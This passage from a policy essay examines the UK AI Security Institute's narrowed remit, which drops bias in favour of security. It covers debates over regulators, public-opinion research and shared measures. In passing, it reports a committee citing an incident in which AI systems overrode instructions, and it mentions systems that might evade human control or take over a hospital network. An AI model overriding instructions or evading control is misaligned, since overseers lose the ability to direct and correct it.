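This is a good argument for a government body that studies such threats, although private firms such as Google and CrowdStrike have supplied much of the public evidence about agents. It is a weaker argument for putting that body's work first, because victims of other AI harms, including harmful content, also depend on powers that only the state has, such as fining a platform or demanding an employer's hiring records.

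### Leaving content to other regulators

Ministers say that removing bias from AISI's remit does victims little harm because other bodies already deal with it. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that existing law applies to AI just as it does to older statistical methods, and that an organisation that discriminates is liable in either case (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, evidence transcript, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office partly supported him, telling the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

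Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* summarises several gaps that the committee's inquiry found. Ofcom indicated that misinformation and discriminatory content online fall outside its remit unless they amount to a crime. The Equality Act doesn't cover dealings between businesses, so it may not apply to the developer of a biased model. The Human Rights Act binds only public authorities.

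Suppose a developer sells a biased shortlisting model to 300 employers. Each employer is responsible for its own decisions, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect the model and then bring a claim against one employer, and the other 299 could go on using it. Narayan acknowledged that most regulators check compliance only after release. He argued that AISI makes up for this by testing models beforehand, but AISI's remit no longer includes bias.

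### Keeping a security body away from speech

Kyle also said that the institute's work didn't centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". That is a sensible limit for a body with close links to the intelligence agencies. If it ruled on which political claims are acceptable, people who disagreed might stop trusting its warnings about cyberattacks, and a new government could press it to change its rulings.

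But Kyle's phrase combines two different tasks, testing for bias and regulating speech. A tester can give a hiring model identical CVs under different names and compare the scores without deciding what anyone may say. In its persuasion experiments, AISI has studied political speech without policing it. The argument is a sound reason to keep AISI from regulating speech, but not to stop it from testing for bias.

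### What the critics of the change fear

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society, objected that the narrower remit could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said its work would include "social harms like bias and misinformation". The department's spokesperson told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities". Both statements may be true, since the institute's remit could include bias without making it a priority, but the government still dropped work it had promised.

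The government can reply that a specialist body works better with fewer subjects, and that moving work on bias to other bodies doesn't mean the victims of bias matter less. This argument depends on whether those bodies can do the work. Witnesses told the committee that regulators may lack the money, expertise and powers. According to a UK Parliament transcript, one witness complained that the government had described its promised AI bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's".

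Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, argued that security and transparency support each other and shouldn't compete. Bias could also weaken security. If a benefits office's fraud model wrongly flags one group of claimants, investigators will spend their time on innocent people while organised fraudsters go unnoticed. A House of Lords committee listed disinformation among AI's near-term security risks, alongside cyberattacks and child abuse material, as reported in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

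But this argument has drawbacks for the critics who make it. If bias matters because it weakens security, a biased hiring model that puts no network at risk will still be the lowest priority. If disinformation counts as a security threat, a security body may end up making the judgements about speech that Kyle wanted it to avoid.

Dudfield also worried about accountability. He warned that if the government paid less attention to training data, it would leave decisions about it to the largest internet platforms, when they should be made "in the democratic light of day". Official security claims can also be hard to check. Burnham, for example, gave no breakdown of the reports in his November figures, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Attacks may have risen sharply, or victims may have become quicker to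 suspect AI after the FBI's mid-November warning about ARTEX.

Officials have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but they could publish the number of reports and the definition of "AI-assisted" without naming a victim. AISI published its report on the July incident, which shows that a security body can be open. But no rule requires such openness when the results are embarrassing.

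Some critics suspect that the security focus serves other interests. In 2024 the Lords committee warned of regulatory capture, in which companies come to influence the rules meant to control them. A narrow remit could suit developers by sparing them questions about bias and training data. In the same week as the renaming, the UK joined the US in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. A year later Lord Rook, a member of the human rights committee, asked Narayan about rumours that the government's wish for a technology deal with the US was weakening its links with other countries. Narayan replied that he had just met ministers from Australia, France and Norway, among others.

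The timing alone is weak evidence of a motive. The government said it had refused to sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. More recent events also make it hard to argue that Britain is simply following Washington. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on AI safeguards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, whereas President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. A focus on security can also mean strict rules for industry. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a proposed regulator that could pause high-risk training and suspend services, which could cost a developer far more than a bias audit would.

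### The human rights committee's answer

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, did not put either group of harms first in its report of 14 September 2026. It concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. It also cited OpenAI's July incident as evidence that AI systems can override instructions, and said developers of powerful models should have to submit new ones to AISI for testing. It recommended bans on AI used to infer people's emotions and on the development of systems that might evade human control.

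The Joint Committee on Human Rights would give most enforcement to a new AI oversight body, which could test systems, order their withdrawal from the market and provide remedies that individuals can afford. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that these protections couldn't wait until the feared harms happened.

Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) object in *AI & Human Rights* that one regulator for the whole economy might know too little about particular industries, such as healthcare and legal services. They also point out that an AI Act would take time to draft and put into effect, so it couldn't help people immediately.

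In September a government spokesperson responded that the UK had the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. Having such an institute doesn't help someone who can't find out why a model rejected their application. The government's full reply was due by 14 November, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

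### Whether one group of harms takes attention from the other

Many critics fear that dramatic warnings about AI distract people from harm that is already happening. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 people in the UK.

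One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was within ten years, or how great its impact would be. Only the last experiment, with 4,800 people, asked all three questions.

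The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the last experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but rated the impact of the two about equally.

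One result suggested that existential headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.3 points, so a fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely.

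The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because reading five headlines is different from following months of news coverage, and the headlines were about human extinction, not cyberattacks. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present problems.

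More importantly, a participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a minister has to divide a limited budget between them. Public concern affects spending and staffing only if ministers act on it, and they may not. Bias was among the harms that worried participants most in 2024, but the British government removed it from AISI's remit in February 2025. To find out whether security work takes resources from other work, researchers would have to track money and staff across departments before and after that change.

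Policymakers sometimes address several AI harms at once. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 followed months of public warnings about extinction, but it also dealt with bias, fraud and privacy. Their focus can also change quickly. In February 2026, Narayan praised a summit in India for moving the discussion from abstract, long-term risks to child safety and violence against women. By November, Burnham was warning MPs about the loss of human control.

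More recent opinion research also finds that people respond to harms close to their own lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The team, which includes staff of campaign organisations, aimed to find messages that would mobilise the public. A test like this can show which message worries people, but not which harm they would pay to reduce. The three topics also have little bearing on the choice here, because only mental health overlaps much with content-related harm, and none of them concerns attacks on networks.

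### Work that serves both aims

Some measures reduce both kinds of harm, so governments do not always have to choose between them. For example, Burnham wants developers to report incidents and to let independent experts check how well they manage risks.

| Measure | Use against harmful agents | Use against harmful content | What ministers still have to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Warns other possible targets of a break-in | Reveals patterns in cases involving chatbots or fake images | Investigators' time |
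| Identity checks | Show who authorised an agent's payment request | Make it harder to pose as a relative or job applicant | Money for checks in different services |
| Access to models for testing | Lets testers measure attack skills | Lets testers look for biased scores or illegal images | Testers and computing power |
| Rules on human review | Require a real check before an irreversible action | Give people a real chance to challenge an automated decision | Trained reviewers |

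The human rights committee wants the law to make clear that the "mere presence" of a person doesn't count as meaningful involvement in an automated decision. The committee was concerned about the people such decisions affect, but the same problem arises when programmers approve an agent's commands without reading them. Research into how to keep reviewers attentive would help in both cases.

Sharing staff and equipment reduces competition for resources between work on different AI harms, but doesn't end it. Suppose a government has 20 people to test models, and each team needs five of them to arrange access and secure computers, whichever harm it tests for. Two separate teams of ten would have ten testers between them, while a joint team would have 15. Ministers would still have to decide how many of the 15 should test for cyberattacks. Testers also can't always switch between harms, since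 an expert in network intrusion may know little about discrimination law.

Money is limited even at AISI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Staff who spend months building a cyber range like Zero Energy can't spend that time testing hiring models. Parliament's time is limited too. A single AI bill could cover both security and human rights, but ministers who want to pass something quickly may be tempted to leave one for later.

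### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes would disappear if both sides accepted the same evidence. They disagree about how likely a catastrophic attack is, whether existing regulators can deal with biased models, and whether security work has taken staff from other programmes. The government could settle the last question fairly easily by publishing staffing figures. It could also have auditors test a sample of hiring models to see how much bias regulators are missing. Estimates of the chance of a catastrophic attack will rely on judgement for much longer, because no such attack has happened.

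Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimates of harm. People can agree that scams and a possible grid attack have the same expected loss but disagree about whether one large disaster is worse than many individual losses. They can also disagree about whether people who can't protect themselves should come first, and about how much secrecy to accept in return for safety.

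The Commons business committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, because ministers answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. This division of work is sensible because AISI's staff can judge better than most people whether an agent could take over a hospital's network, but they can't use that expertise to determine how many fraud victims it would be right to leave without help to prevent such a takeover.
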